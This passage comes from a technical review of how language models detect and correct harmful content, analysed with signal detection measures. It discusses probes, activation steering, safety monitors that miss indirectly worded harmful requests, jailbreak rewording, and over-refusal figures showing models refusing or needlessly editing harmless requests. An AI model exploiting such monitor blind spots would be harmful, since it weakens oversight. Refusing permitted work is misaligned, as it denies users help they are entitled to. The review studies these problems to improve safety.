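Another check is to assign the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and token. The probe then has no real pattern to learn, so its AUC on the test set should be about 0.5. A higher value may mean that near-copies of the same passage are in both the training and test sets. It can also occur if the tester used test results to pick the best of 62 layers, since one of them will look good by luck.

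Shuffling the labels can't detect a probe that reads topic or style instead of harm. Such a probe would pass the test because random labels destroy the link with topic and style as well as the link with harm. To detect it, the tester needs harmful and harmless passages matched on topic and style.

#### Held-out sources

The final test should include harmful and harmless passages from sources not used to train the probe or choose the layer. For work on self-correction, at least one source should be text the tested model wrote. The tester should report results for each source separately, because a high average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

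Testing a probe on another kind of error is even stricter. Kumaran and colleagues' probe for verdicts on trivia reached an AUC of 0.986 on trivia but only 0.587 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on the second task reached 0.934 on trivia. So a probe trained to detect overdoses may not detect insults, even if one trained on insults detects overdoses.

A probe can also fail on a new version of the model. In most of the model families Llorente-Saguer tested, a direction fitted to the original model still worked after the developer trained the model to follow instructions. In Gemma 3, however, the hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate was 75.1% with a newly fitted direction and only 17.5% with the old one. Testers should check a probe again after any further training, especially if the training used the probe's score.

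### Testing whether the model uses the evidence

A probe that passes all these checks shows only that information about harm is present. To learn whether the model uses it, a tester has to change the activations and see whether the corrections change. They could, for example, add the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless passages and subtract it from those of harmful ones. If the model uses this information to correct itself, it should correct more of the harmless passages and fewer of the harmful ones.

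As a control, the tester should make changes of the same size in random directions, since any large change can disrupt a model's writing. The tester should also check that the text stays fluent, because a change that is too strong can leave the model unable to correct anything.

A clear effect could mean that the direction increases the evidence of harm, or only that it makes the word "Wait" more likely. To tell which, the tester could adapt the test with "Certainly" and "No" by asking the model to write "blue" after a harmful passage and "green" after a harmless one, then repeating the test with the colors swapped. If the direction carries evidence of harm, it should push towards "blue" in the first version and "green" in the second, whereas a direction that promotes a particular word should push towards the same word both times. Because this test asks the model to respond to harm, the tester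 would still need to count spontaneous corrections separately.

A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, a second token carried the same information as the line break. Llorente-Saguer found something similar with directions, comparing a method that took the highest value of each activation across the prompt with one that read only the last token. In the same layer, the two methods' directions for harmful requests were 73 degrees apart, averaged over four models. Both separated harmful from harmless requests well, and removing one direction barely affected detection with the other method. There may be no single harmfulness direction, and a model could keep correcting itself after a tester has removed the one the probe used.

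Testers can deal with this by transferring evidence as well as removing it. In the paracetamol example, the tester would run the model on the same answer with both tablet strengths, then copy the activations at the word "eight" from the 1 g version into the 500 mg version. If the model now corrects advice that is safe for 500 mg tablets, those activations are enough to trigger a correction. As a control, the tester would copy activations from another 500 mg conversation instead. Repeating the transfer at later tokens would show how long the evidence can affect what the model writes.

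## Finding out why subtle harms go uncorrected

A model that allows eight 1 g tablets a day and never corrects itself may have failed in one of four ways. Its activations may barely distinguish the dangerous dose from a safe one. They may distinguish the two well, but the model may correct itself only when the evidence is overwhelming. The evidence may be in the activations but not affect the next word. Or the model may detect the harm but leave it in place, because something such as an instruction to be brief suppresses the correction, or because the correction is itself wrong.

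The table shows what each failure would look like in a test.

| Explanation | Pattern in the corrections | Pattern in the probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is weak | Few hits on subtle harm, and more hits only at the price of many false alarms | Subtle harmful passages score little higher than matched harmless ones |
| The threshold is high | Few hits and almost no false alarms, though the model still corrects harm that is blatant enough | Harmful and harmless passages score far apart, and the model corrects only the highest-scoring ones |
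| The evidence does not reach the decision | The same as for weak evidence | Harmful and harmless passages score far apart, but the scores hardly predict which ones the model corrects |
| Something suppresses the correction, or it fails | The model misses even blatant harm in one setting and corrects the same text in another, or it breaks off and leaves the harm in place | Harmful and harmless passages score far apart in both settings |

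A model may leave subtle harms uncorrected because its evidence of harm is weak or because that evidence doesn't reach the decision to correct. Both lead to the same corrections, so a tester needs a probe to tell them apart. More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

### One threshold, two hit rates

A model can miss most subtle harm even if it applies the same threshold to subtle and blatant harm. The worked example at the start had a d' of 2.49, a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average harmless passage. Suppose the d' and hit rate are for blatant harm, and subtle harm has a d' of only 1.0. The model then catches 26% of subtle passages, because the average one is 0.64 standard deviations below the threshold.

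| | Blatant harm | Subtle harm |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 2.49 | 1.0 |
| Hit rate with 5% false alarms | 80% | 26% |
| c at that threshold | 0.40 | 1.14 |
| False alarm rate needed for 80% hits | 5% | 44% |

To catch 80% of the subtle harm, the model would have to lower its threshold to 0.16 standard deviations above the average harmless passage. It would then correct 44% of harmless passages, which would make it useless to most people.

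The two values of c invite a mistake. They seem to show that the model is more reluctant to correct subtle harm, but the threshold is the same in both columns. If t is the distance from the centre of the harmless curve to the threshold, then t = −z(F), and the formulas for d' and c combine to give:

c = t − d'/2

Here t is 1.64 for both kinds of harm, and c differs between them only because d' differs. Anyone comparing kinds of harm should report t as well as c.

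Even t can mislead if the tester uses a single pool of harmless passages, because both kinds of harm then share one false alarm rate and so have the same t by construction. A model might need more evidence before it corrects health advice than before it corrects instructions for a weapon, and the tester needs separate harmless passages for each subject to find out. If the model's d' for health advice were also 2.49 and its hit rate were 26%, t would be 3.13, and the model would correct fewer than one in a thousand harmless passages about health.

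### Evidence for softly worded harm

No study seems to have measured how often models correct themselves mid-answer as the harm becomes more subtle. The nearest comparison, by Xu and colleagues, sorted harms by severity but did not control for salience. For small but dangerous factual errors, such as a wrong dose, the closest evidence is Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model judged implausible wrong answers more accurately than plausible ones. Most other studies measure how well models and classifiers detect implied harm in text from other sources.

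*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes tests of Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral on 1,500-token prompts in which harmful sentences made up a quarter of the text. All three models identified explicit harm more accurately than implied harm. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) covers conversations that are harmful without being openly offensive. Classifiers built to detect explicit toxicity had low AUCs on these conversations, so lowering their thresholds would not have made them accurate.

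Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, attribute both false alarms and misses to models responding strongly to toxic language and to mentions of vulnerable groups. A monitor that relies on such words will flag harmless text that contains them and miss hateful text written without them.

Sometimes the evidence isn't in the passage. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), readers need outside knowledge to understand some hateful posts. In the paracetamol example, part of the evidence is in the question.

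*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to varying salience alone. Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim the same across the three versions of each. Karne gave every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Each monitor had a fixed threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless requests.

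| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma answered | 53% | 11% | 2% |
| Linear probe on Gemma, AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe on Gemma, flagged | 43% | 79% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 3, AUC | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Llama Guard 3, flagged | 15% | 77% | 94% |

The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the monitors did have weaker evidence about the indirect requests. For the probe, d' fell from about 2.9 on the direct versions to 1.9 on the indirect ones. For Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, it fell from 2.2 to 0.7. The harm signal in Gemma's own activations also fell, by 3.8 standard deviations (measured on the harmless requests), for the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version.

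Softer requests still led to harmful answers in most cases. Karne had two judge models grade the answers as replies to the original request, and for 297 of the 344 requests, both rated at least one answer harmful. The signal had changed much more than the severity of the result.

The monitors were partly detecting bluntness. Karne measured how the activations of another classifier, Qwen3Guard, shifted between the indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests. When this shift was added to the activations for indirect harmful requests, Qwen3Guard flagged 96% of them instead of 26%, although their text was unchanged. A random shift of the same size had no effect. The high AUCs for blunt requests may therefore overstate how well the monitors detect harm, because the harmless comparison requests were not equally blunt.

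The misses were due more to the monitors than to the requests, since one monitor can easily detect a subtle harm that another often misses in the same text. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of both harmful and harmless requests, it caught 89% of the new indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 24%, and flagged only 1.1% of indirect harmless ones. When trained with the three versions of harmful requests alone, it caught 98% but flagged 16% of indirect harmless requests.

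### Predicted refusals near the boundary

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports a result that also looks like weak evidence about subtle cases. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then received each request in a new conversation. The requests covered ten topics and five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. A hit was a refusal the model had predicted, and a false alarm was a predicted refusal that didn't happen.

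| Model | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama had a much higher d' than GPT-5.2 but was less accurate, because it predicted far too many refusals.

Gondil then sorted the requests by how often each model had refused them. For requests near the boundary, which a model refused 20–40% or 60–80% of the time, d' was only 0.5 to 2.1. Gondil concludes that the models predict their own behavior less well there.

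But sorting by refusal rate would lower d' even if the models' self-knowledge were equally good everywhere. Suppose a model can state exactly how likely it is to refuse any request, and whether it refuses on a given attempt is otherwise random. Its d' across all requests is high because most refusals are of requests that it nearly always refuses. Among requests with a one-in-three chance of refusal, it can't predict which attempts will end in a refusal, so its d' is zero.

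The study's design adds to the problem. Each request came in three wordings, and the requests near the boundary are, with few exceptions, those that a model refused in only one or two of them. To score well on these requests, the model had to predict which wordings it would refuse, which is a different and harder task than telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

The group of safe requests, with refusal rates below 20%, should contain no refusals, so it should have no hit rate. GPT-5.2's reported d' for this group is 1.78. Its false alarm rate was 3.6%, and if the half-case adjustment sets the missing hit rate to 50%, the formula gives 1.8. The reported fall in d' from 1.78 for safe requests to 0.51 for those just inside the boundary therefore provides almost no evidence about sensitivity.

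Dividing the requests by harm level is fairer, because harm levels don't depend on what the models did. Sonnet 4 mispredicted its behavior on 20.7% of "likely harmful" requests and 9.0% of "borderline" ones. These error rates reflect how often refusals occurred as well as how well the model predicted them. The refusal rate was 57% for likely harmful requests and 0.3% for borderline ones, so always predicting an answer to borderline requests would have been wrong 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% for Sonnet 4.

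We can still roughly estimate sensitivity for the likely harmful requests. Of Sonnet 4's 63 errors across all levels, 60 were false alarms. If the 57% refusal rate is Sonnet 4's own, its d' at this level was between about 2.0 and 2.6, compared with 3.5 overall. Sensitivity was probably lower for these requests, although any overall figure that includes the easiest requests will be higher than the figure for a hard subset.

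A tester who sorts passages by how often the model corrects them would create the same artificial fall in d'.

### Evidence that does not reach the decision

Models' activations represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that models recognise harm they don't act on, and built a monitor called Latent Guard to use that recognition. It compares the activations at the end of a request with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. If a model has good evidence of harm that it doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse, Latent Guard should catch harmful requests that the model answers.

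Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 models with 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful requests used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak techniques, and some of the harmless ones contained violent or criminal-sounding words. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians, and d' is calculated from them.

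| | Harmful requests caught | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% | 1.0 |
| The model's own refusals | 32% | 1.2 |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 44% | 1.5 |

The monitor did worse than the models' own refusals when it used activations from the end of the request, which should show harm rather than the coming refusal. It did better with activations from just before the reply, but there it may only have detected the model's decision to refuse.

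To find out which, Mishra and colleagues used requests that one of two models refused and the other answered. A score that reflects only the request can't be higher on refused requests than on answered ones for both models, because each model refused exactly the requests the other answered. They therefore calculated an AUC for how well each model's scores predicted its own refusals, added the two AUCs and subtracted 1. The result is 0 if both models' scores rank the requests identically, and it rises as each model's scores follow its own decisions more closely.

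On a separate set of ordinary harmful and harmless requests, the median across pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Mishra and colleagues tried 38 combinations of probe, training set and position. Only the combinations that followed the model's own decision did clearly better than its refusals.

Some of the advantage over refusals also came from how replies were labelled. The study identified refusals by standard phrases. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests, all lacking these phrases, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. A monitor that flagged the requests behind these others was scored as catching harm that the model had largely avoided.

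These results count against the idea that models hold a lot of unused evidence of harm, at least for reworded requests. They also conflict with an earlier comparison by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in which Latent Guard caught 75% of persuasive jailbreaks on Qwen2 and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 ranked persuasive requests better than Latent Guard in all 15 models. The earlier figures are hit rates with each monitor at its own threshold, so Latent Guard may have caught more jailbreaks partly because it flags requests more readily.

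The gap between what probes detect and what models correct looks wider for harm in a model's own text, but the harmful answers in those tests were mostly blatant. Comparing models that disagree would also work there, with a tester giving two models the same supplied beginnings and keeping those that only one model corrected. If each model's probe scores are higher for the beginnings it corrected itself, the probes are at least partly detecting the decision to correct. If both models' probes rank the beginnings alike, the scores are more likely to reflect the harm, although they could also reflect topic or wording.

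### The self-correction blind spot

Models correct many errors in a user's message that they leave alone in their own answers. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the difference with wrong answers and faulty solutions, mostly in mathematics. None of the errors was harmful. In one condition the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was at the start of the model's answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

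1 − (share of right final answers after the model's error) / (share of right final answers after the user's error)

A value of 0 means that it made no difference whether the error was in the user's message or the model's own answer, and 1 means that the model never recovered from an error in its own answer. The average over 14 models without special training in reasoning was 0.645. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the same models could often reach the right answer when the user had made the error.

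Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B answered correctly in 11.7% of cases without the added word and 86.8% with it, which is close to its 84.3% in reasoning mode. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the usual training sets of example answers, which contain hardly any corrections. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

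It is harder to say which stage fails, because all of the test items contained errors and the false alarm rate therefore can't be measured. Models may need more evidence to correct their own text than a user's, or they may have less evidence of errors in it. "Wait" could work by lowering that threshold, but then it would also lead models to change correct answers.

Besides the source of the error, the two conditions differ in what the model has to do next. After a user's message, the model has to write a new answer and can solve the problem afresh without noticing the mistake, whereas after its own finished answer it can just stop. In Tsui's simplest example, the model's answer to 1 + 1 began "The answer is 3", and the model added nothing.

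An intervention on two of the models gives firmer evidence that an error's position matters. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between errors in the model's answer and the same errors in the user's message. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed an error in its own answer usually made it reach the right answer more often. Random changes of the same size had little effect unless they were very large. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must trigger corrections in some other way.

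Tsui supplied the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own slips. Other tests used errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same error appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in 4.3–10.8% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may not have known the right answer. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

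*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) did measure sensitivity, but by asking for ratings rather than waiting for spontaneous corrections. When a model rated code it had just written in the same reply, its ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUC of 0.89 (d' of about 1.7). When the same code appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the AUC was 0.99 (d' of about 3.3). A more lenient threshold could not produce this difference. When the model rated code it had just written, its ratings of faulty code rose more than those of working code, bringing the two groups closer together.

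The loss disappeared when a different model rated the code, even when the code was in the same position in the conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Tests that supply the beginning of the text may therefore miss a loss of sensitivity that affects only text the model wrote itself.

### Suppressed and failed corrections

A model can also leave an error uncorrected because the task seems to allow no room for a correction. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this with 300 false statements in users' requests. One request asked for the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", though the car reached customers in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it received the request alone. When the user said the request was for a literature review and asked for only the outline, in LaTeX, the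 model described the 2008 launch as a fact.

Chen and colleagues counted a correction as suppressed if the model corrected the plain request but accepted the false statement in at least one of up to ten versions with a task added. By this measure, the rate was between 19% and 90% for eight models. With so many chances to fail, the measure exaggerates how often a model fails in any one conversation. A separate test with a single version of each request gave lower rates for the same models:

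| Model | Accepted at least once in up to ten versions | Accepted in the single version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The first column counts only statements that the model corrected in the plain request, and the second counts all 300. Without a task, these models accepted at most 5% of the statements as fact.

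Instructions about what to leave out had the largest effect of any single addition. A mild one, such as "skip the intro", raised acceptance by an average of 10 percentage points, and a length limit raised it by 9. Information about the user and the purpose of the text made almost no difference. GPT-5.1 accepted 90% of the false statements when instructed to state everything as fact without caveats, compared with 10% when the only instruction was a length limit. Adding an order to ignore safety guidelines lowered acceptance from 90% to 38%, perhaps because the order made the model more cautious.

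Chen and colleagues argue that the models register the error in both conditions but don't act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the activations at the false statement were nearly identical with and without the task. But the instructions about format and content came after the statement, and later words can't affect earlier activations. The similarity shows that these instructions didn't erase any information about the error there, but establishing that the activations contained such information would require comparing true and false statements.

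The researchers also restored many of the corrections by adding a direction to Qwen3.5-9B's activations that separated corrections from compliance. The model then corrected 58% of 134 statements it had previously accepted, but its accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 78% to 61%. The researchers didn't try the intervention on true statements, so it may simply have made the model more likely to object to any statement.

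These are users' mistakes, but such instructions forbid extra comments like "Wait, that's wrong". A tester could run the paracetamol passages once as an ordinary question and once with a request for fifty words and no caveats. If the model corrects "eight" only in the ordinary version, it can detect the error, and the instruction has either suppressed the correction or raised the threshold.

Blatant passages help separate those two effects. Raising the threshold should have little effect on harm that is blatant enough, but an instruction that blocks a fixed share of all corrections limits the hit rate however obvious the harm is. In the worked example, blocking two thirds of corrections would lower the hit rate from 80% to 27% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 1.7%. The usual formulas would then give a d' of 1.5 instead of 2.49 and a c of 1.4 instead of 0.4, which would wrongly suggest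 that the model had weaker evidence and a higher threshold.

In the steering tests by McKenzie and colleagues, about half of the restarts didn't improve the answer, so the tester should count failed corrections separately. For the paracetamol passages, that means recording both whether the model stopped partway and whether the number of tablets it then gave was safe.

### Predicted results for the four explanations

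All four explanations can account for the same hit rate, but they predict different results once the tester also measures false alarms, lowers the threshold and trains a probe. In every row of this invented example, the model corrects about a quarter of subtle harmful passages. The tester then lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, for instance by instructing the model to correct any possible mistake.

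| Explanation | Hits and false alarms before | Hits and false alarms after | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 26% and 5% | 64% and 26% | 0.76 |
| High threshold | 26% and 0.1% | 64% and 1.7% | 0.96 |
| Evidence does not reach the decision | 26% and 5% | 64% and 26% | 0.96 |
| Two thirds of corrections suppressed | 27% and 1.7% | 32% and 9% | 0.96 |

Two hundred matched harmless passages would produce about ten false alarms if the evidence is weak and probably none if the threshold is high, so even a small test can distinguish these explanations. Suppression would produce only about three, which makes it harder to recognise from the first hit and false-alarm rates. It becomes clear after the threshold is lowered, because the hit rate hardly rises.

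Real instructions won't move the threshold by exactly one standard deviation, and an instruction to look for mistakes may also improve the evidence. The most direct check for suppression is therefore to remove whatever might be causing it. If a word limit is blocking two thirds of the corrections, dropping the limit should bring the hit rate in this example back to 80%, with false alarms at 5%.

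## Over-correction in models trained to correct themselves

Developers can lower a model's threshold by training it to correct itself more often. Several training methods have made it much harder to get harmful answers from models, but a model that corrects itself more readily may also correct text that was fine. Most studies of these methods measure safety gains in detail but needless corrections only indirectly, through general test scores or answers to harmless requests.

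### What over-correction costs the reader

Suppose a model is correctly telling a user with 1 g paracetamol tablets to take one tablet at a time and no more than four in 24 hours. The model can spoil this answer in four ways.

| Form | What the model does | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Stops after "one tablet at a time" and declines to give dosing advice | The daily limit |
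| Restart | Abandons the answer and writes an equally good one | Time, and some confusion if the abandoned version stays on the screen |
| Needless edit | Changes "four" to "two" | Correct information, and perhaps adequate pain relief |
| Hedge | Keeps "four" but adds that the figure may be wrong | Time, and a reason to rely on a correct figure |

A needless edit can do more damage than a refusal, because the model may replace a safe number, such as a dose, with a dangerous one. Frequent false alarms also make real corrections less useful. A reader who has seen a model withdraw several correct statements has less reason to believe "Wait, that's wrong" when a dose really is too high.

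The loss is easiest to see when a system withholds an answer the model has already written. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports 305 refusals on one set of medical questions. Of these, 266 were empty, but the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the user would never have received. The provider's system blocked these answers, so they aren't self-corrections, but a model that refuses late wastes its work in the same way.

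### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but they often also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls these "seemingly toxic prompts". Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often a model refuses such prompts, which gives a false alarm rate for requests.

Besides its 250 safe requests, XSTest contains unsafe ones in similar wording, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 requests, because language models generated them by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. Its hard subset contains about 1,000 requests that several large models had refused, so refusal rates on it are high by design.

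*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The models refused 0.4–2.8% of the XSTest requests, so XSTest no longer distinguishes them well. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals, they refused 15.2–45.2%.

As with probes, d' depends heavily on the choice of harmless examples. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests would have a d' of 3.2 if it refused harmless ones at the highest of these XSTest rates, and 1.4 if it refused them at the highest FalseReject rate.

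Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Adding the two together would attribute nearly four times as many refusals to the model as it wrote.

Refusal rates also differ between models far more on some subjects than on others. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of trials with harmless prompts, although there were only 12 such prompts. It also refused every borderline prompt, so its refusals carried little information about which requests were harmless. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the prompts.

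#### Why requests are only a stand-in

A low refusal rate on these benchmarks doesn't show that a model leaves its own harmless text alone, because most refusals seem to happen before the model has written anything. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, only 24 of the 3,696 refusals that providers returned for four Claude models contained any part of an answer.

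The alarming words may also appear only in the answer. A request for advice on cleaning a bathroom is harmless, but a good answer may include a warning that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas. A model that accepts the request could still break off at that sentence. Refusal rates also don't count restarts, needless edits and hedges, since the final answer can still be helpful.

A tester can adapt the benchmarks to measure false alarms in the middle of an answer:

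1. Have the tested model answer the harmless requests, and keep the answers that a person judges correct and safe.
2. Cut each answer just after its most alarming sentence.
3. Have the model continue from that point several times.
4. Count refusals, restarts, changes to correct statements and added hedges separately.

Adding answers to ordinary requests that happen to contain alarming sentences, such as the one about bleach, would make the test broader.

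### Starting over with a reset token

An early training method lets the model discard its answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B a reset token. When the model writes this token, the software shows the user only what follows, but the earlier text remains in the model's input.

In the first of two training stages, the models learned to continue the beginnings of unsafe answers with the reset token and a safe answer. In the second, they learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In some pairs, the better answer reset from unsafe text to a safe answer, while in others the worse answer reset from safe text to an unsafe answer. No pair penalised a reset from safe text to another safe answer, the usual form of a needless restart. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention such pairs as an option but left them out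 for simplicity.

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, ordinary training | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, reset training | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Answers to harmful requests that contained a reset | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| Score on a general conversation test, ordinary training | 5.20 | 6.68 |
| Score on a general conversation test, reset training | 4.96 | 7.12 |

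Llama reset half of its answers, although the version with ordinary training gave an unsafe answer to only about one request in twenty. Some of the extra resets may have been needed, since a model that can discard its text may begin more answers badly. But Zhang, Chi and colleagues accept that some were false positives. In one of their examples, the model declines to write a tutorial on spreading fake news, resets, and then declines again in different words.

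On these harmful requests, users of the Llama model would wait about a second longer for the first word they could keep, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. The models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety. For ordinary chat prompts, the study shows the reset rate only as a plot, and it doesn't test harmless text that looks alarming, where false alarms are most likely.

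### Setting the threshold with a bias

A special token turns the hidden threshold into something a developer can adjust. Before a model chooses a token, it gives each one a score z, called a logit. The developer can add a bias b to the score of the reset token, whose probability becomes:

p = e^(z + b) / (e^(z + b) + the sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so a bias of 5 multiplies them by about 148 and a bias of −5 divides them by the same amount. If the software acts whenever the token's probability exceeds one half, the bias moves the threshold without changing the evidence.

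In this invented example, the natural logarithm of the odds averages 2 for harmful text and −10 for harmless text, with a standard deviation of 5 for both.

| Bias | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 27% | 0.1% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 66% | 2.3% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 92% | 16% | 2.4 | −0.2 |

Going from −5 to 0 raises the hit rate by 38 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by about two. Going from 0 to 5 raises them by 26 and nearly 14 points, respectively.

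Zhang, Chi and colleagues tried biases from 0 down to −20 on their Llama model. At −5, the model was about as safe as before and most of the delay disappeared, which suggests that many of the resets the bias prevented had been unnecessary. At −20, the share of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, still below the 5.2% for the version with ordinary training. Since a bias of −20 divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million, the remaining benefit probably came partly from training that made the model less likely to start harmful answers. Raising the bias above 0 did not make the model safer.

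#### The red flag token

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* by Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), the model learns to write a special token at any point in a harmful answer and then continue as it would have without it. The token only marks the answer as harmful, so the effect of a false alarm depends on whether the provider blocks the answer, sends it for review or ignores the flag.

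The training raises the probability of the flag in harmful answers and penalises changes to the model's other predictions, both after a flag and in harmless conversations. The penalty for harmless conversations has the largest weight. General test scores stayed close to those of the original models. The trained models flagged nearly all harmful answers when attackers supplied the first words or sampled repeatedly.

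The researchers describe the bias but chose a simpler method, which flags an answer when the token's probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5, and 1% for Mistral. A threshold of 0.1% is equivalent to adding a bias of 6.9 and flagging the answer when the resulting probability exceeds 50%. The method therefore flags answers even when the model is very unlikely to generate the token.

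Training can cause false alarms. If the model learns to write the flag from the first word of an answer, it learns to judge the request, and it also becomes more likely to flag refusals, which are harmless. For Llama and Mistral, the researchers therefore began the training signal 16 tokens into the answer.

They measured false alarms on 159 harmless prompts, 119 from ordinary conversations and 40 that resembled harmful requests. They report hits against false alarms only as plotted ROC curves, for a model that an attacker had retrained, so we can't calculate d' at particular settings. Even if none of the 159 prompts had triggered a flag, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 2%.

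### Removing only the offending passage

Discarding a long answer because of one bad sentence is wasteful. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back to the harmful passage and replace it. The model writes a special token, copies the passage, writes a second special token and then gives a safe replacement. It can continue the answer from there.

Each safety policy has its own tokens, and developers can set a separate bias for each policy. A service for medical researchers could make corrections of medical information less likely without affecting corrections of racist language. Separate biases would help when false alarms are concentrated in one subject, because a single bias would also reduce hits in the others.

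The researchers tested the method by giving models answers to continue that began helpfully and then turned harmful. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of 100 cases after ordinary instruction training, 45% after training to reset and 9% after BSAFE training. BSAFE models scored within half a percentage point of the originals on two mathematics tests.

The mathematics scores are weak evidence about over-correction, because solutions to mathematics problems rarely contain anything alarming and the BSAFE training data included practice problems from both tests. The study does not report a false alarm rate on harmless text.

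#### A loss of quality and its repair

Some of the same researchers later found a large drawback that had not shown up in the mathematics tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.0 to compare answers to chat requests. A model trained on data made by BSAFE's method won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

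The paper attributes the problem to the training data. A language model had written both the questions and the answers for BSAFE, and many of the answers were generic or poor. The replacement method, BSAFE+, starts with good answers from the model being trained and inserts a harmful passage into each one. The model learns to remove the passage and continue with its original answer. The model trained this way won 49.4% of comparisons.

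Better data therefore removed nearly all of the loss. The study doesn't give the number of comparisons, and even 1,000 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a small loss remains possible. The result also doesn't show how often either model corrected harmless text, so the low win rate may have come entirely from dull answers rather than false alarms. To find out why a model lost, testers should compare answers that contain corrections separately from those that don't.

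#### Penalising needless corrections

Sel, Keshava and colleagues also shortened the correction. Their model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, and the software removes those tokens from the text the user sees. This used about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, saving roughly three seconds on a hosted model.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from rewards. A second language model, the critic, judged whether each answer contained a violation and whether each correction was necessary.

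| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without correcting anything | 1.0 |
| Removed a real violation and continued well | 1.0 |
| Removed a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Removed harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in the answer | −1.0 |

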